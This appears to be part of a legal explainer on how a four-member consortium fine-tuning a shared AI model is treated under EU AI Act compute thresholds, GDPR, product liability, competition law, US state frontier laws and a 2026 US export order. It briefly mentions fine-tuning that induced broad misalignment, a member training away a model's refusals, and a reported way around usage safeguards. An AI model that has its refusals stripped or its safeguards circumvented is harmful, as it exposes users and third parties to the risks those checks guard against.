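|---|---|---|
| B, C and D train on A's behalf, and A releases the merged model | The test does not apply | A remains the provider of the whole model |
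| B releases its own derivative of A's base model | B's 4×10²⁴ | B does not become a provider on this test |
| The consortium fine-tunes an outside company's base model and releases one merged version | Either 4×10²⁴ for each member or 1.2×10²⁵ in total | Unsettled |
| B, C and D release separate derivatives and cannot find out or estimate the base model's compute | 4×10²⁴ each, against a replacement threshold of about 3.3×10²⁴ | Each may become a provider |

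The first situation is closest to the consortium of four. Under the guidelines, later development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification, and A controls the official copy. B, C and D could object that they are independent companies pursuing their own aims, not working on A's behalf. If the Commission decided that they were working on A's behalf, A would already have a provider's duties for the whole model, so the total compute B, C and D used would make no difference.

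Whether to add the partners' training compute together matters more when the base model comes from outside the group, but the guidelines do not settle the question. They refer to a downstream modifier and its modification, without explaining how to treat several modifiers whose work ends up in one file. Their annex requires a provider that merges weights to include the compute used to train all of them in the model's cumulative total. That supports adding the partners' compute, as does the fact that users receive a single model. If each partner's compute were counted separately, a company could avoid the test by dividing a large training run among three partners. But the annex covers the total for a merged model and does not expressly extend the rule to separate modifiers.

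Even an agreed total may not decide the matter. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a reported total of 1.2×10²⁵ could represent from 0.84×10²⁵ to 1.56×10²⁵. Members should therefore document how they calculated their figures. The figures should include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for examples later discarded, but can leave out ordinary testing.

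The fourth situation arises when a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk. The Commission then replaces that figure with 10²⁵, the level at which it presumes such risk. A third of that is about 3.3×10²⁴, which is less than the compute used for any one member's update. A could therefore turn its three partners into providers by keeping its training compute secret, so the partners should insist on getting the figure in writing.

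Repeated updates raise a similar problem. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by another law firm, points out that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's changes should be added together over time. If they were, and D used 4×10²⁴ operations every year on its derivative, it would pass the threshold in the third year. Orrick recommends keeping a running total.

A small update can also be significant. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that a compute threshold may miss changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour or risks. The experiments in which training on a few thousand examples of insecure code led to broad misalignment support this concern. The guidelines allow for such cases because the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission's FAQ is less clear, since it states that modifiers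 become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third. A member that has trained away the model's refusals should not rely on that wording to avoid being treated as a provider.

### What must the provider do?

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
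- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, but not if the model presents systemic risk. The Commission presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, and A's base model used three times that many. A must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

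A needs the other members' help with nearly all of this. It can't summarise the training content without knowing what B, C and D used. It must also publish that summary, even if B would rather not reveal that it trains on contracts. The Commission treats the theft of weights as a serious incident, so A may have to report a theft from D's machines.

If a member becomes the provider of a modified version, its documentation, copyright policy and summary need to cover only the modification. Its safety duties are wider if the original model has systemic risk. The modified version is then presumed to present such risk too, so the member has to notify the Commission and assess the risks itself.

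Responsibility is less certain below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for a modified model, even if it had no part in the modification. An exception may apply if the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act does not require small modifiers to report their changes to the original provider, so A needs a contractual right to that information. Whether D is responsible for a derivative may depend more on whether it puts its own brand on it than on how much training it did.

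Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 50 million euros, the maximum fine is 30 per cent of turnover. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model. A could switch off its own service within minutes, but it would depend on the other members to stop using their copies. So far the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

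### When does a use become high-risk?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products or services built around a model. A system can be high-risk because of what it does, regardless of how much compute went into the model. The Act's high-risk list includes using AI to price life or health insurance for individuals, but not car insurance.

Suppose C, which insures cars, starts selling life insurance and uses the shared model to set premiums. This new purpose makes the existing system high-risk, so C becomes its provider under Article 25, even if C has not changed any of the model's weights. C also becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, or makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk.

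A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose the provider assessed. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described and assessed in advance are not substantial modifications. This exception resembles the FDA's advance approval of updates and gives C a reason to define its planned updates before release.

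A keeps some responsibility when C takes over. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, notes that a modification may affect the original provider as well as the new one. Under Article 25, the original provider of the system has to cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under draft guidance from the Commission, which Mayer Brown summarises, the Commission will assume that a provider intended high-risk uses too if it presents its system as broadly applicable without excluding them. A therefore has to either clearly exclude high-risk uses in its sales material and instructions or take on the high-risk duties itself.

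The Digital Omnibus postponed most of these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, so the delay does not justify postponing A's documentation or safety tests.

### What do the US state laws require?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. In the example, the base model and the three updates together used 4.2×10²⁵ operations, which is less than half of California's threshold but far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

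A model closer to today's frontier could cross California's compute threshold during joint fine-tuning. If the base model had taken 9×10²⁵ operations, the three updates would bring the total to 1.02×10²⁶. The updates would clearly count if A had trained them all itself. It is less certain that A has "applied" the modifications when B, C and D do the training, and no court has decided the point. A member that only fine-tunes a model above the threshold may not count as a frontier developer, because the law defines that term partly by how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use on the model.

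All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The revenue figure includes the revenue of companies under common control. Four independent members would not normally have to add their revenues together, but a joint company controlled by A would probably have to include A's.

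New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly covers large frontier developers. They must publish their safety protocols, register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If both states' laws apply to A, it should plan for the shorter deadline. B, C and D would then have to report incidents to A within hours, because A cannot report incidents it does not know about. Members that do business in Illinois should also check whether that state's SB 315 requires them to have an audit.

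### Who controls the personal data?

B's contracts contain names and addresses, and C's claims may describe injuries. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it is responsible for following the regulation's rules. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers under Article 26.

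A member can be a joint controller of data it has never seen. In a 2018 case about Facebook pages, the Court of Justice held that joint responsibility does not require every party to have access to the personal data. If all four members agree to train on C's claims for a common purpose, keeping the claims on C's machines protects the data but does not by itself free A, B and D from responsibility.

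That responsibility can differ between stages. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the court held that a shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, C alone could be responsible for how it collected the claims, while all four members could be jointly responsible for the training. If D then used its derivative to profile its own customers, D alone would probably be responsible for that.

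Joint controllers must agree who will inform people, answer their requests and carry out the other duties, and must make the essence of that arrangement available to those people. But a person whose claim was used by C can exercise their rights against any of the four members. If several controllers are responsible for the same harm, each may have to pay the full compensation and can then recover the others' shares. A member avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the harm.

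The weights themselves might contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether a particular model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from it. If a checkpoint has memorised C's claims, each member with a copy may be holding health information about C's customers, and removing it may require the kind of retraining that is hardest to organise after a merge.

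### Whom can an injured person sue?

A new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by software. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them online.

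A would be the obvious defendant if the patient received the wrong dose from a service that A sells under its own name. The patient might also sue B as the manufacturer of a defective component. This argument is untested, and a lawyer could describe B's update either as software inside A's product or as a set of numbers with no function of its own. D has a stronger defence if it supplied only documents, because the directive does not treat mere information as a product.

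A member also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Where product-safety law does not define a substantial modification, a modification counts as substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. B could meet that test with an update that uses far less than one third of the original compute, for example one that removes warnings about drug interactions from its derivative. It is not settled how courts will relate this test to the AI Act.

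When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The court can order companies to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if they refuse. A complete audit trail could therefore help A avoid this presumption, even if it also helps the patient prove that the members ignored a failed test. Measuring how much each update contributed to the error may help the members divide the compensation among themselves afterwards.

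The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and certain damage to property and personal data. It would not help the company that missed a payment deadline because the shared model overlooked a contract clause. That customer would have to claim under its contract with A or under national negligence law.

### May competitors train a model together?

Competition law generally allows rivals to do research together, but not to use the project to fix prices, divide customers or weaken competition between them. In a fine-tuning consortium, B and C may compete for the same customers, and each may learn from the audit trail when the other will release a product, what it plans to charge or which clients it is losing. Under EU law, even a single exchange of sensitive information can be an infringement.

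The EU exempts some research agreements from its ban on anticompetitive agreements. If the members compete with one another, their combined share of the relevant market normally must not exceed 25 per cent when they sign. All members must also have full access to the final results for further research and use, with limited exceptions. An agreement that gave A the weights and D only an online service might therefore lose the exemption. It could still be lawful, but the members would have to justify it on its own merits.

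This complicates some of the safety measures in the earlier sections. Locking the weights to protect them from theft also denies D its own copy. A joint promise to release no model until all four are satisfied could prevent harm, but it could also keep a better product off the market. The members' position is stronger if they tie each restriction to a documented risk, apply it only as long as necessary and leave everyone free to set prices and sell competing models. They can also have the tester withhold commercial details from their sales staff.

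In the United States, courts usually weigh the benefits of a genuine research venture against its harm to competition. Members can notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. Notification limits private claims over the notified work to actual damages instead of three times that amount, but it does not make price-fixing lawful.

### What if a government cuts off foreign members?

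On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals on its staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities.

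The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

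Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. And a rule about military intelligence in particular countries is an unusual basis for restricting every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order.

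On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It ended the order on 30 June, after an 18-day suspension, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Suppose A and B are American, C is Canadian and D is German, and A receives a similar order. A might have to stop sending checkpoints to C and D, close their accounts, and keep its own foreign engineers away from the model. C and D could still sign a checkpoint's hash, but they could not test the checkpoint. Only A and B could examine it, so a rule that requires three informed approvals would stop all releases. The members should not respond by letting A and B decide alone, because an order against one company would then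 give the American members control of the model.

A safer rule would freeze merges and releases while the order lasts, except for emergency restrictions and returns to approved checkpoints. C and D would keep their votes and stop paying for computing they cannot use. If the order lasted more than, say, 60 days, they could leave on the agreed terms. The members could also ask for an exemption like those the department granted to some partners in June.

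D may already have checkpoint 41 in Germany. US export law can apply to American technology abroad, so D might need a licence to send the file to C. It is hard to say whether that law covers weights trained partly in Germany from an American base model. If the copy is encrypted, D could do little with it if the order stopped A from supplying its part of the key. The members need legal advice before they move any copies, since a transfer meant to defeat an expected order could itself be an offence.

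### Who answers for what?

This table assumes that A (American) sells the shared model in the EU under its own name, and that B (American), C (Canadian) and D (German) train updates for it and release derivatives.

| Matter | Who probably answers | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the shared model | A, as coordinator and provider | Whether the consortium itself could be the provider |
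| EU duties for D's derivative after 4×10²⁴ operations of training | A for the shared model, and possibly D if it uses its own brand | Whether to add earlier updates or those of other members |
| C's use of the model to price life insurance | C, as provider of a high-risk system | How much information A must give C |
| California and New York frontier laws | A, if the model exceeds 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Whether other members' training counts as A's |
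| Joint training on C's claims | All four, if they decided on it together; C alone for collecting the claims | Whether the finished weights contain personal data |
| Injury to a user of A's service | A, and possibly B if its update was defective | Whether an update is a component |
| Exchange of prices or customer plans | Every member that took part | Whether shared safety limits restrict competition |
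| US export order against A | A must comply; C and D may lose access | Whether remote use is an export, and whether the order reaches D's existing copy |
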